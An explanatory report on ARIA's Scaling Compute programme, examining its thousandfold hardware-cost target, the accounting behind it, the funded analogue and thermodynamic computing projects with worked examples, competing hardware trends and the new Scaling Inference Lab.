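# ARIA's Scaling Compute programme and cheaper AI hardware

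## What is Scaling Compute, and why does it aim for a thousandth of the cost?

Scaling Compute is a British research programme that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, launched it in March 2024 and has since put nearly £100m into it. About half pays universities and companies to try unusual ways of computing, such as circuits that calculate with electric currents instead of digital ones and zeros. The other half pays for a laboratory, added in 2026, that tests new hardware in working systems.

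AI uses processing power, or compute, in two ways. Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both usually happen on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, the most common of which is the graphics processor (GPU). Scaling Compute started as a programme about training.

### ARIA and its Programme Director

The UK Parliament established ARIA in January 2023, and the science department sponsors it, according to Imperial College London's *New collaboration to transform the performance and sustainability of AI models* (2025). ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the American defence agency that funds high-risk research. It gives a technical expert, called the Programme Director, a budget and fairly broad freedom to pick a neglected field, set a goal, choose projects and cut the ones that fail. Directors usually serve three years,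 with a possible two more. In ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, the agency's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, argues that this limit encourages bolder choices. Scaling Compute was ARIA's first programme. By August 2026, the directors had launched 15 programmes and funded more than 200 teams, Fisher wrote in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*.

Its director is Suraj Bramhavar, an electrical engineer who joined in October 2023. ARIA's *Our team* says he had helped Intel turn silicon photonics, which moves data with light on silicon chips, from a research effort into a business. He then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he and Jeffrey Chou built a small computer out of four electronic oscillators. Connected oscillators tend to fall into step, like pendulum clocks on the same shelf. If the strengths of the connections encode a problem, the pattern the oscillators settle into encodes an answer.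 MIT News' *Nature can help solve optimization problems* reported that the prototype, built from about $20 of parts, found the right answer to 98% of more than 2,000 random problems. Four oscillators have only sixteen possible patterns, so this tested the principle but hardly tested the scale. Bramhavar thought 500 oscillators might compete with existing computers and 1,000 might beat them.

The research led to Sync Computing, a company that Bramhavar co-founded and served as chief technology officer. Its business moved away from oscillators to making better use of ordinary cloud computing. Bramhavar later told ARIA that running the spin-out had taught him about the trade-off between long-term impact and near-term profit, and that this was part of ARIA's appeal.

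Bramhavar's term is now ending. According to ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Compute*, two people will succeed him: one will run the new laboratory, and the other will develop new programmes in the same field. The original research projects run until autumn 2027, so someone else will probably have to judge whether they met the target he set.

### The argument, and how much of it is evidence

The idea goes back to Bramhavar's *Nature computes better* (2023), a short paper from October 2023 about what computing could borrow from physics and biology. A month later he narrowed it to a programme thesis, *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023). After taking feedback and running workshops, he decided to concentrate on training, because he found that most hardware research was about inference, while a model's abilities depend on how well people can train it. ARIA published the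 call for proposals, *Scaling compute* (2024), in March 2024.

The case for the programme is roughly that chips no longer get cheaper on their own, while AI needs ever more of them. Most of AI's computation consists of a few operations that don't need exact answers, and nature does comparable things with very little energy. On this view, engineers should build hardware that uses physical processes to perform those operations directly.

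The part about chips is the best documented. Factories and lithography machines at the leading edge now cost so much that few firms can take part, and ARIA put the cost of training the largest models at over £100m. But Bramhavar's conclusion that computing's growth trajectory "has now clearly ended" is stronger than the evidence. In its call, ARIA listed two other routes to better performance, new arrangements of existing building blocks and better algorithms, and noted that the world's largest firms were pursuing both vigorously. Even if shrinking transistors no longer brings worthwhile gains, AI can get cheaper by those routes without ARIA's help, and any new technology has to beat that falling price.

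Engineers call the few operations computational primitives, and Bramhavar named three in the thesis: matrix multiplication, matrix inversion and Monte Carlo sampling (exploring a problem by drawing many random examples). Every modern AI model depends on matrix multiplication. Standard training doesn't use inversion, but ARIA hoped that making it very cheap would let researchers revisit training methods that have so far shown no significant advantage, partly because inversion costs so much. By the time of the call, ARIA had replaced sampling as a named target with the connections between chips.

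The physics comes in with precision. To add two numbers, a digital chip needs a set of transistors arranged as logic gates. Join two wires, however, and the currents in them add up by themselves (Kirchhoff's law). Multiplication works too, because the current through a resistor equals the voltage across it times the resistor's conductance (Ohm's law). Suppose a grid of resistors stores a matrix as conductances G_ij, and the inputs arrive as voltages V_j. The current on output wire i is then

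I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j

and that is a matrix multiplication, carried out where the numbers are stored.

Currents are noisy, so the answer is approximate. Bramhavar argued that AI could tolerate this, because designers of digital chips had already cut the number of bits per calculation without much harm. His example was an accelerator that runs models with 4-bit numbers. This supports his argument, but it concerns inference on a digital chip, where the rounding is predictable. Training adjusts billions of numbers by tiny amounts, and errors that hardly matter in a single answer can be larger than those adjustments. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Fixing the Future*, Bramhavar acknowledged that engineers who leave digital logic devote a lot of resources to fighting noise, which in most cases cancels out the benefit. He also hoped to use noise as a source of the random numbers that many AI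 methods need, which digital chips have to generate artificially.

The appeal to nature is mostly analogy. Bramhavar called natural systems an "existence proof" that far more efficient computing is possible. In *Nature computes better* he wrote that one user's ChatGPT session takes about 150 times the power of a human brain, and when ARIA announced its awards he put the brain's advantage in learning at "a factor of a million". He gave no calculation for either figure. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 150 times that is 3 kilowatts, roughly the draw of four large GPUs, and a machine of that size normally serves many users at once. The brain also does a different job. Its existence shows that some kind of energy-efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone can reproduce it in silicon or use it to train a language model.

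The same paper contains a better argument, based on physics. Bramhavar wrote that flipping a bit in a digital chip takes about 1,000 times the theoretical minimum energy, and that sending that bit across the chip takes another 10,000 times more. That leaves room for improvement. But if moving data takes so much more energy than switching, a chip whose arithmetic used no energy would still use nearly as much as before unless it also moved less data.

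The figure of 1,000 does not follow from any of this. In the thesis, Bramhavar cited published projections of gains above 1000x for analogue and optical multiplication, but these covered only one component, and he listed the accuracy of ARIA's cost estimates among his open questions. The better reason for such a large target is that new computing technologies have tended to fail on scale, manufacturing or price, and the gain has to be big enough for industry to bother switching. The large target also rules out proposals for a slightly better GPU. Bramhavar told IEEE Spectrum that after four years he expected only a viable path towards a finished machine, not the machine itself.

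David "davidad" Dalrymple, another Programme Director at ARIA, was concerned about the risks of more computing power for AI. In ARIA's *Scaling compute in the age of AI + taking inspiration from nature* (2023), an interviewer asked Bramhavar whether the two programmes were in conflict. He answered that if both succeeded, society could have AI that was "both safe and transformative". His answer doesn't address what would happen if hardware became cheap but the safety work didn't succeed. Dalrymple has since handed over his programme, which has shifted towards cybersecurity.

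### A thousandth of what?

ARIA designed the programme to demonstrate that the hardware costs of training large AI models can fall by more than 1000x without relying primarily on leading-edge fabrication. Leading-edge fabrication means making chips at the smallest current feature sizes, which only a few factories can do.

ARIA based its cost estimate on MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train or run set AI models. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, aims for tests that are neutral between hardware designs, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025), so an unconventional chip could in principle compete with a GPU. ARIA's worked example used a published result in which 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs trained a GPT model to the required quality in 58.3 minutes. ARIA put the total capital and operational cost at £4.4m.

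That figure is odd for a run that took about an hour. The run used 512 GPUs for 58.3 minutes, or about 497 GPU-hours. *InferenceBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that tune inference software, uses a price of $1.99 per H100-hour, the on-demand rate of the cloud company Runpod. At that rate the whole run costs about $990. Renting cost more in 2024, but even at five times the Runpod rate the run would have cost around $5,000.

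So the £4.4m must be almost entirely the cost of the hardware itself, charged to a single one-hour job, rather than the price of using the machine for an hour. Electricity accounts for perhaps £90, since an H100 of this type draws at most 700 watts and the 512 chips used about 350 kilowatt-hours. The figure is probably not the full purchase price, because it comes to about £8,600 per GPU, at a time when press reports usually put an H100 at $25,000 or more. ARIA gave no breakdown, and may have used something nearer to manufacturing cost. It warned that the true cost would be higher, because it had left out network switches, optical cables and cooling.

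"A thousandth of the cost" has to refer to the price of the machine. ARIA is asking for a system that costs about £4,400, a thousandth of £4.4m, and does in an hour what 512 H100s do. If the phrase referred to the bill for a training run, commercial hardware would already have met the target, because anyone can rent enough GPUs to do the benchmark run for less than £4,400.

The hour is essential because, by ARIA's accounting, someone could cut the cost by a factor of 512 by buying a single H100 and waiting three weeks (ignoring that the model is too big for one GPU's memory). ARIA therefore sets its target as a frontier of time against cost, so a slower machine has to be cheaper still.

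The benchmark also doesn't cover a whole training run. The model is GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, according to a report on a later MLPerf round in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #MLPerf*. But entrants start from a partly trained copy and stop when it reaches a set quality. We can estimate the largest share of a full run this could be by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computation. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 497 GPU-hours amount to no more than 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. OpenAI's figure for training GPT-3 from scratch was about 3.1 × 10^23. **The benchmark therefore covers at most about 1% of a full run.** A full run on the same machine would take at least three and a half days, and the rental bill would grow in proportion, but the purchase price would not change.

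Bramhavar complained to IEEE Spectrum that a leading AI researcher must either join a very large technology company or raise £100m. Cheaper machines would help with that, but owners also pay for power. One H100 running at full power for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which costs about £6,100 at 25p per kilowatt-hour, compared with ARIA's figure of £8,600 for the chip. If the chip became a thousand times cheaper and drew the same power, the combined cost would fall by a factor of about 2.4. The programme therefore needs energy savings nearly as large as its hardware savings, and ARIA requires the teams to estimate both.

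### Money and dates

ARIA divided its 2024 call into technical areas and gave each a ceiling.

| Part of the programme | What ARIA wanted | Up to | Awards expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold Solutions | Working hardware for matrix inversion, matrix multiplication or chip connections | £26m | 2 to 4 |
| Bold Ideas | Laboratory demonstrations of more radical concepts | £8m | 3 to 5 |
| Simulation | Open-source software to predict how a new design would perform, and at what cost, at full scale | £5m | 1 |
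| Test and evaluation | Outside checks on the targets and on the teams' cost estimates | £3m (indicative) | separate tender |

The funding totals £42m. Bold Solutions had to be compatible with CMOS, the standard way of mass-producing silicon chips, while Bold Ideas could use any manufacturing method. Some of the component targets were as ambitious as the overall one. For example, a matrix inverter had to be accurate to within 1% while using a tenth of the time and a thousandth of the energy of the best alternative. ARIA allowed up to four years, split into three phases, and wanted prototypes by the end of the second and an analysis of the full system by the end of the third.

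ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), published in October, named 12 teams and gave the total funding as nearly £50m, both more than the call had allowed for. Two of the projects build simulators, two work on networking and eight work on new primitives. The selection was narrower in scope than the call. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) explains that ARIA favoured large, centralised training and new uses of existing CMOS because these had a clear path to mass production. It turned down many proposals it thought excellent, including some on memory materials and optical computing. The portfolio is rather conservative for a programme inspired by nature, but sensible if the goal is to lower the price of computing.

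The other £50m came in 2026 with the Scaling Inference Lab, the testing laboratory, and brought the total to nearly £100m.

### The target starts to move

Four months after the awards, Bramhavar was already questioning whether the programme had the right target. The 2024 target concerned pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data. In *Moving Targets in AI* (2025), Bramhavar named two important developments since the target was set. OpenAI had released reasoning models, which improve their answers by doing much more inference, so pre-training mattered less. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published methods for training models much larger than GPT-3 at lower cost. Bramhavar conceded that ARIA had not specified or predicted that training would take several forms, each with different hardware requirements.

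He thought many media reports had got the size of DeepSeek's savings wrong. The accounting is also part of the problem, because DeepSeek reached its widely repeated figure of about $5.6m by pricing GPU-hours at $2 each and leaving out the purchase of the machines. ARIA did the opposite with its £4.4m, so the two figures should not be compared directly.

Bramhavar asked the 12 teams whether to replace the cost target with a standard hardware measure, such as operations per second per watt. They overwhelmingly said no. They reasoned that hardware specifications always miss something, and that cost decides more than anything else whether a technology leaves the laboratory, "so long as all costs are properly accounted for". That seems right, but a cost target makes success harder to verify. A team can measure operations per second per watt on a bench, but it can only estimate what its design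 would cost in mass production, so the programme has to rely heavily on whoever checks the estimates.

ARIA had first advertised for such a checker in June 2024, in the tender *Scaling compute* (2024), which offered up to £1m for reports every six months. After the review it advertised again in *Scaling Compute* (2025), offering one team up to £2m for quarterly reports under a contract from May 2025 to September 2027. The winner would pick current AI models, measure how they run on commercial accelerators, and estimate the cost of pre-training, fine-tuning (shorter, later training for a particular purpose) and inference. It would have to extrapolate for large systems, because repeating a large model's full training run would exceed the budget.

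It is not clear who won the tender. *Scaling Compute* (2026), ARIA's September look back at the programme, mentions the continuous benchmarking but not who does it. The obvious candidate is a group from Imperial College London, the University of Edinburgh and EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. That month they released a benchmark called TEAS with Scaling Compute money, according to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026). TEAS compares Nvidia and AMD GPUs with newer chips from Tenstorrent and Cerebras on realistic tasks, including ones where the model uses outside tools, and it counts the cost of both renting and buying. This is close to what the tender described. However, Imperial and Edinburgh also share one of the two simulator awards with Cambridge, and that award could have funded TEAS instead. ARIA's 2024 call also barred holders of research awards from acting as the evaluators.

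TEAS measures inference, whichever contract paid for it, and so does the new laboratory. The programme has therefore put half its money into inference, although it originally chose training because inference was crowded. ARIA now describes its target differently too. In 2024 it promised to cut the hardware cost of *training* large models, but in the look back it describes the 2024 target as a thousandfold cut in the cost of *running* large-scale AI. A chip could meet the second goal and be useless for the first, and ARIA picked its 12 projects with training in mind.

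## How are the funded technologies meant to work, and what have they shown?

The table below lists the 12 projects. Their aims come from ARIA's project list, and the results from Normal Computing and Rain AI.

| Team | Idea | Aim, or result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Imec | Simulator for systems that mix kinds of logic, memory and connections | Aim: estimate their efficiency and cost |
| Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge | Simulator that traces a model's operations down to the hardware | Aim: predict how future systems would train the largest models |
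| Alphawave Semi | Circuits linking chips with light | Aim: connect tens of thousands of accelerators up to 150 metres apart |
| Oxford | New optical network for AI systems | Aim: remove the communication bottleneck |
| Cornell | Training methods that tolerate low precision | Aim: train models on hardware designed for inference |
| Fractile | Analogue matrix multiplication inside memory | Aim: run leading models orders of magnitude faster |
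| King's College London | Brain-inspired multiplication using random bits | Aim: cut the cost of developing models |
| KU Leuven | Part-analogue circuits that settle into an answer | Aim: find the best of a huge number of combinations |
| Normal Computing | Matrix inversion with noisy oscillators | Result: first chip produced data in August 2025 |
| Signaloid | Approximate matrix inversion on a digital chip | Aim: speed up inversion with ideas from analogue computing |
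| Rain AI (Jack Kendall) | Transistor arrays with feedback | Aim: multiply quickly by the inverse of a matrix |
| Rain AI (Benjamin Scellier) | Equilibrium propagation, a way to train analogue circuits | Result: an image classifier, trained in simulation |

The American chip company Qualcomm agreed in June 2025 to buy Alphawave Semi, one of the companies ARIA had chosen, for about $2.4bn. Another, Rain AI, which held two of the 12 awards, has nearly closed. The Information reported that almost all of Rain's employees had left after it failed to find a buyer, and that OpenAI had bought some of its patents. In 2019 OpenAI had signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51m on Rain's chips if a pilot succeeded, but it never bought any. Rain's two projects, which are among the eight on new primitives, may therefore have no company left to turn them into products.

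### Multiplying with resistors

Fractile's approach, analogue in-memory computing, uses a grid of resistors to multiply by a matrix, with voltages as the inputs and currents as the outputs. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), store it as conductances in microsiemens, and apply 0.1 volts to the first input and 0.3 volts to the second. The currents, in microamps, are

I_1 = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5

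I_2 = 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7

The grid does all four multiplications at once, and a grid with a thousand rows and columns would do a million.

Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually store each number in two resistors and subtract one current from the other. The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert its inputs into voltages and its output currents back into digital numbers. Bigger grids need fewer conversions per multiplication, because a grid with n rows and n columns performs n² multiplications with only 2n conversions. But they also add more currents together on each wire, so the output converters need finer resolution, which takes more energy.

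ARIA gave Fractile £5m, according to Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme*, and the company plans to use the technology in its own inference hardware. The main doubt about using it for training is precision. ARIA itself says that whether the method can be precise enough for large-scale training "remains an open question". The Cornell team is addressing this by looking for training methods that tolerate imprecise hardware.

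Researchers outside the programme have measured what such chips can do today. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of image generators on analogue hardware, used a 28-nanometre chip, which doesn't need leading-edge fabrication. The chip holds 8.8 megabits in four memory arrays and draws 86 milliwatts. The researchers modelled the chip's noise from measurements of real chips, checked the model on 100 of them, and used it to simulate the image generators. They did not run a whole generator on one chip.

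The chip stores very little compared with what a large model needs. At 4 bits each, GPT-3's 175 billion weights (the numbers set during training) would fill about 80,000 of these chips, with a total silicon area of more than a square metre. A GPU avoids this by keeping the weights in separate, denser memory chips and fetching them when needed, but in-memory computing is meant to eliminate that data movement. So Fractile's aim of very high density matters as much to the cost as its energy use does.

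### Inverting a matrix with noise

Standard training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This can be slow when the error is much more sensitive to some changes than to others, because the steps overshoot back and forth in the sensitive directions and make little progress in the rest. Second-order methods correct for this by multiplying the step by the inverse of a matrix that describes the error's curvature. If the error is exactly quadratic with a single minimum, one such step reaches it. But on a digital computer, the time to invert a matrix with d rows grows roughly as d³, so inverting one with twice as many rows takes about eight times as long.

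Normal Computing wants to leave the inversion to physics. Its circuits contain electrical oscillators connected through capacitors, and the user sets the strengths of the connections to match a matrix A. *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) gives the energy of such a system as

V(x) = ½ Σ_ij A_ij x_i x_j

where x_i is the state of oscillator i. Electrical noise constantly jostles the oscillators, and its strength acts as a temperature T. Once the circuit reaches equilibrium, it visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−V/T), so low-energy states are common and high-energy ones are rare. This is a bell curve in several dimensions. Its covariance, which records how each pair of oscillators varies together, equals T times the inverse of A. To invert the matrix, one only has to watch the noise for long enough and measure the covariance.

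For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the energy is x_1² + x_1x_2 + x_2². The middle term raises the energy when both oscillators have the same sign, so they tend to take opposite signs and their covariance is negative. If T is 1, each oscillator has a variance of 2/3 and their covariance is −1/3. The inverse therefore has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Multiplying the original matrix by this inverse gives 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1 for the first entry and −2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 0 for the second, which match the identity matrix.

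The method's main weakness is that it needs so many readings. The error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of readings, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many. Getting the typical error down to 1% takes about 26,000 independent readings for this tiny matrix, and about 10 million for a well-behaved matrix with 1,000 rows. ARIA wants 1% accuracy ten times faster than the best alternative, so the circuit has to settle and produce readings very quickly.

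Normal had a working circuit before the ARIA award. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board with eight oscillators, all connected to each other, that inverted matrices and drew random samples. In *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion*, Melanson, Hunter Gordon and colleagues inverted an 8 by 8 matrix on three copies of the board, a task that takes an ordinary laptop about a microsecond. The error fell as the readings accumulated and then stopped falling. They attributed the remaining error to imperfections in the experiment, which more readings can't fix. They expected the time to invert a d by d matrix to grow as d² instead of d³ on larger circuits, but they described beating digital hardware as a future goal.

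The principle doesn't depend on Normal's particular circuit. *Thermodynamics-Inspired Computing with Oscillatory Neural Networks for Inverse Matrix Computation* (Tsormpatzoglou, 2025) derives the matrix inverse from a different model of coupled oscillators. It is less clear that inverting matrices this way would make training cheaper. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) proposes a training method that runs the inversions on thermodynamic hardware, but the timings in its plots come from an Nvidia A100 GPU.

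With ARIA's support, Normal Computing moved from circuit boards to silicon. ARIA's *March update* says the company created its CN101 chip in June 2025 and first tested it that August, when it produced data as hoped. This is evidence that the chip works, which is a real achievement for such an unusual design, but it doesn't show that the chip is efficient. Normal claimed up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency on selected tasks when it announced that the design had gone to the factory, before anyone had tested a chip. Its later page, *NORMAL ASICs*, said that benchmarking "will validate performance". ARIA said it remained unclear how far the approach could scale or whether it would work across different models.

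CN101 is also quite different from the original project, which was about inverting matrices to train large models. Normal designed the chip to run diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, though it can also do linear algebra. It uses a method called a lattice random walk, in which a random path moves up or down by steps of a fixed size, so the hardware can work with random bits instead of more precise random numbers. *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) predicts that dedicated hardware could speed up such calculations by many orders of magnitude. Normal raised $50m in March 2026 in a round led by the Samsung Catalyst Fund, although Fortune (2026) called the prototype an early step in a longer effort.

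### Learning from a nudge

Training a network requires its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The standard method, backpropagation, finds the gradient by calculating backwards through the network. This is awkward for an analogue circuit because it requires an accurate mathematical description of the circuit, including its flaws. Equilibrium propagation instead gets the gradient by letting the circuit settle twice and comparing the results.

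Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, explain the method for any system that settles into a state of low energy. First the system receives an input and settles into its free state, which is its answer. Then a weak force pulls the output towards the correct answer. If E is the original energy, C is the error and β is the strength of the pull, the total energy becomes F = E + βC, and the system settles into a slightly different, nudged state. For a weight θ,

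gradient ≈ (1/β) × [∂F/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂F/∂θ in the free state]

Suppose a network has one weight θ and one output h, with energy ½(h − θx)² and error ½(h − y)². The input x is 1, the weight is 2 and the correct answer y is 3. The free output is 2 and the true gradient is −1, so the weight should go up. With β = 0.1, the nudged output is about 2.09, and the formula gives a gradient of −0.91. If the system also settles with an equal push away from the correct answer, the output is about 1.89. Comparing the two nudged states and dividing by 2β gives a closer estimate of −1.01. This two-sided version worked best in the paper's experiments.

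The team used it to train a 10-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. On the first guess alone, the error rates were 33.81% and 32.35%. Earlier work on equilibrium propagation had gone no further than ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so this is a large step for the algorithm, though small by the standards of current AI. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had a top-five error of 15.3%.

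All of this work was done on GPUs. Kerjan and colleagues chose a kind of network that behaves like an ordinary one after training, which made the comparison with backpropagation fair, but they wrote that it was unclear whether hardware could run its nudged phase efficiently. They concluded that the obstacles to training larger physical systems may come more from the systems than from the learning rule, which is encouraging for Scellier's project but raises doubts about the hardware it is meant to serve.

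Noise is one likely obstacle, because the method subtracts two nearly equal measurements and divides the difference by a small number, which magnifies any error. In tests on a smaller network, the results barely changed for values of β between 0.0002 and 0.1. A real circuit would probably have to stay near the top of that range, since in the one-weight example a β of 0.0002 moves the output by only 0.01%.

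### How much can one cheaper part save?

Suppose all three mechanisms work. Whether they make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper depends on what else is in the machine. If a share f of the cost falls by a factor k and the rest stays the same, a machine that used to cost 1 now costs (1 − f) + f/k. The total gain is therefore

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If matrix multiplication accounts for 90% of the cost and becomes 1,000 times cheaper, the gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. **A thousandfold improvement in the main operation makes the machine only about ten times cheaper.** Making multiplication completely free would hardly help, because the gain can never exceed 10. With 99% of the cost the gain is about 91. To reach 1,000, the parts that don't improve must make up less than 0.1% of the original cost.

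Those parts include memory, data movement, conversion between analogue and digital, and software. ARIA saw the problem with data movement early on, and in its programme thesis it asked for technologies that either handle both the arithmetic and the data transfer or work at a large enough scale to spread out the overhead of the transfer. In its call for proposals, ARIA also required its efficiency measure for matrix multiplication to cover the whole system, which prevents teams from making a result look better by counting only the arithmetic.

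Fractile aims to keep a model's weights where the arithmetic happens. The Oxford team wants to send data by light through glass so that hundreds to thousands of accelerators fit inside a single computer, according to the University of Oxford's *Large ARIA grant will help Oxford engineers revolutionise the architecture of AI*. ARIA said Alphawave Semi aimed to carry more than 10 terabits per second through each millimetre of its interface.

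For matrix inversion, large savings require large matrices. A matrix with d rows contains d² numbers, all of which the chip has to load, while the digital method takes about d³ steps. If loading a number takes about as much time or energy as one step of digital arithmetic, the chip can save at most a factor of about d, even if the inversion itself takes no time or energy. That limit is about 8 for Normal's circuit board, where d is 8, and a thousandfold saving needs matrices with about 1,000 rows.

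Software is a harder problem. Nvidia's programmers have spent years tuning code for its chips, and they are still finding large gains. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported that software changes alone had made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times faster since the previous round of the benchmark. A new kind of chip starts without years of tuning. The programme's simulators can show what a design might achieve with good software, but programmers still have to write that software.

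### Can ordinary chips get there first?

Some of Scaling Compute's competitors claim gains larger than the programme's 1000x target. The American firm Extropic also builds chips that compute with thermal noise. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, told Communications of the ACM, in *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, that the approach gives gains of about 100x in niche applications and up to 10,000x in specific cases. *ZettaLith* (2025) describes a specialised digital machine for inference and projects that it would be 2,325 times more cost-effective than the leading GPU racks of 2025. This would beat ARIA's target without analogue physics, but the machine could not be used for training, and it exists only as a design, so the projection does not show that a built machine would reach 1000x.

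Other public programmes support similar research. ARCHYTAS, a European project, is studying how to combine standard silicon with analogue accelerators in one package, according to *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025). In the United States, a DARPA-sponsored research programme helped to fund *SCALE-Sim v3* (2025), a simulator for AI accelerators. It performs some of the same functions for grid-shaped digital chips that ARIA's two simulators are meant to perform for less conventional designs.

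The toughest competitor is the ordinary GPU. Koparkar (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast per GPU as its predecessor, GB300, in the November 2026 MLPerf training results. In a provisional inference result, Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as much output per watt as GB300 when running Kimi K3, a large open model, for AI agents, with each user receiving at least 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second. Large companies are also designing their own accelerators. Google (2026) published results in the same training round for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU chip.

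None of these figures measures cost, since a GPU that is twice as fast may also be more expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would take about 26 years to reach 1000x (1.3^26 is a little over 900). If performance per dollar doubled every year, it would take ten years.

Suppose a technology achieves the whole thousandfold gain and arrives in 2034, 1,000 times cheaper than the hardware of 2024. At 30% a year, ordinary chips will have improved about 14-fold by then, so the new technology will still be about 70 times cheaper. But ordinary chips would match the tenfold gain from a single improved operation in about nine years. ARIA accepts that its baseline keeps moving and says the targets need "constant recalibration".

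## Does the programme give the UK more control over its computing?

Sovereign compute is computing capacity, or the technology behind it, that a state can rely on without permission from another state or a company. This can mean that a country owns the machines on its soil, that its companies own the chip designs, or that it controls the factories that make the chips. Scaling Compute helps most with owning designs. It helps the UK own machines only indirectly, through other parts of government that buy them. It gives the UK no factories, but if it succeeds, British designers will have more foreign factories to choose from.

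*UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) describes a US export order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and British firms that had started building on them lost access overnight. Hazell, who works on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". It is a weaker case for sovereign hardware, because the order applied to models, and a British firm with its own computers would have been no better off unless it had another good model to run on them.

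### How the Scaling Inference Lab works

A start-up with a new chip has few ways to show what the chip can do, because the largest suppliers sell processors, network and software together as closed systems that do not accept rival parts. ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* calls the lack of an open platform a key bottleneck, which the Lab is meant to remove.

CommonAI, which consists of a non-profit company and a provider of computing services, runs the Lab. The investment firms Anthemis and Cambridge AI Venture Partners launched CommonAI in September 2025. Five months later it announced an initial £16m grant from ARIA, out of the £50m total (CommonAI, 2026). In October it chose Kao Data, a commercial data-centre operator, to host the Lab (Kao Data, 2026).

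The plan is to build a new rack, a cabinet of connected computers, every six months. Each rack contains only one unproven technology, such as an accelerator, a type of memory or a network, because if a rack with three new parts did badly, nobody would know which one was responsible. Users run real AI models on the rack, and the Lab compares the whole system with commercial ones. ARIA pays for integration and testing, and the partner has to match this with money or technical work. ARIA did not ask for matching funds in its original funding rules.

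Testing components in a working rack is a good way to deal with the problem behind Amdahl's law. ARIA notes that an improvement in one component may disappear, or become much more valuable, in a full rack. A simulator can estimate which will happen, but confirming it requires a working rack.

Uneven software tuning could still make the comparison unfair. An earlier version of ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* said that the company Sequrity.AI would optimise the software on the first clusters and help ensure that the Lab compares them with the best commercial systems. That would give the company some reason to tune the clusters more thoroughly than the systems they are compared with. Bramhavar promised start-ups a "rigorous, independent platform", and the easiest way to back that up would be to publish the settings for both systems so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

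### What the first clusters test

The Lab is working with a company called Quettaflop AI on the first of its test systems, which it calls clusters. This one tests whether cheap or older GPUs can still do useful inference using pipeline parallelism, which divides a model's layers among several chips. With an 80-layer model and eight GPUs, each GPU holds ten layers and passes its results to the next. The GPUs exchange little data. If the model represents each token by 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, a GPU sends only about 16 kilobytes per token, so the cluster doesn't need the fast, expensive links in Nvidia's newest systems.

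The drawback is speed. If each GPU takes 10 milliseconds to do its part, and the time to send data is ignored, a token needs 80 milliseconds to get through all eight. A model has to finish one token before it starts the next, so each user receives 12.5 tokens per second. The cluster can serve eight users at once by working on a different user's token at each stage, which gives 100 tokens per second in total. More users would keep the GPUs busier but wouldn't speed up anyone's answer. Old GPUs are therefore best suited to work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. They also tend to use more electricity per token, which could cancel out some of the savings.

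The second cluster combines different kinds of accelerator and gives each the work that suits it. Its partner, the London start-up Callosum, writes software that divides AI tasks among chips. For example, a large model on a powerful GPU might plan an AI agent's task while smaller models on cheaper chips carry out the steps. ARIA wrote that Callosum would show "dramatically better cost-performance gains than single-model approaches". It is strange to announce a result before the experiment, and the comparison is flawed because several small models may be cheaper than one large model on any hardware. To find out what the mixed chips contribute, the Lab would also have to run the same set of models on ordinary GPUs.

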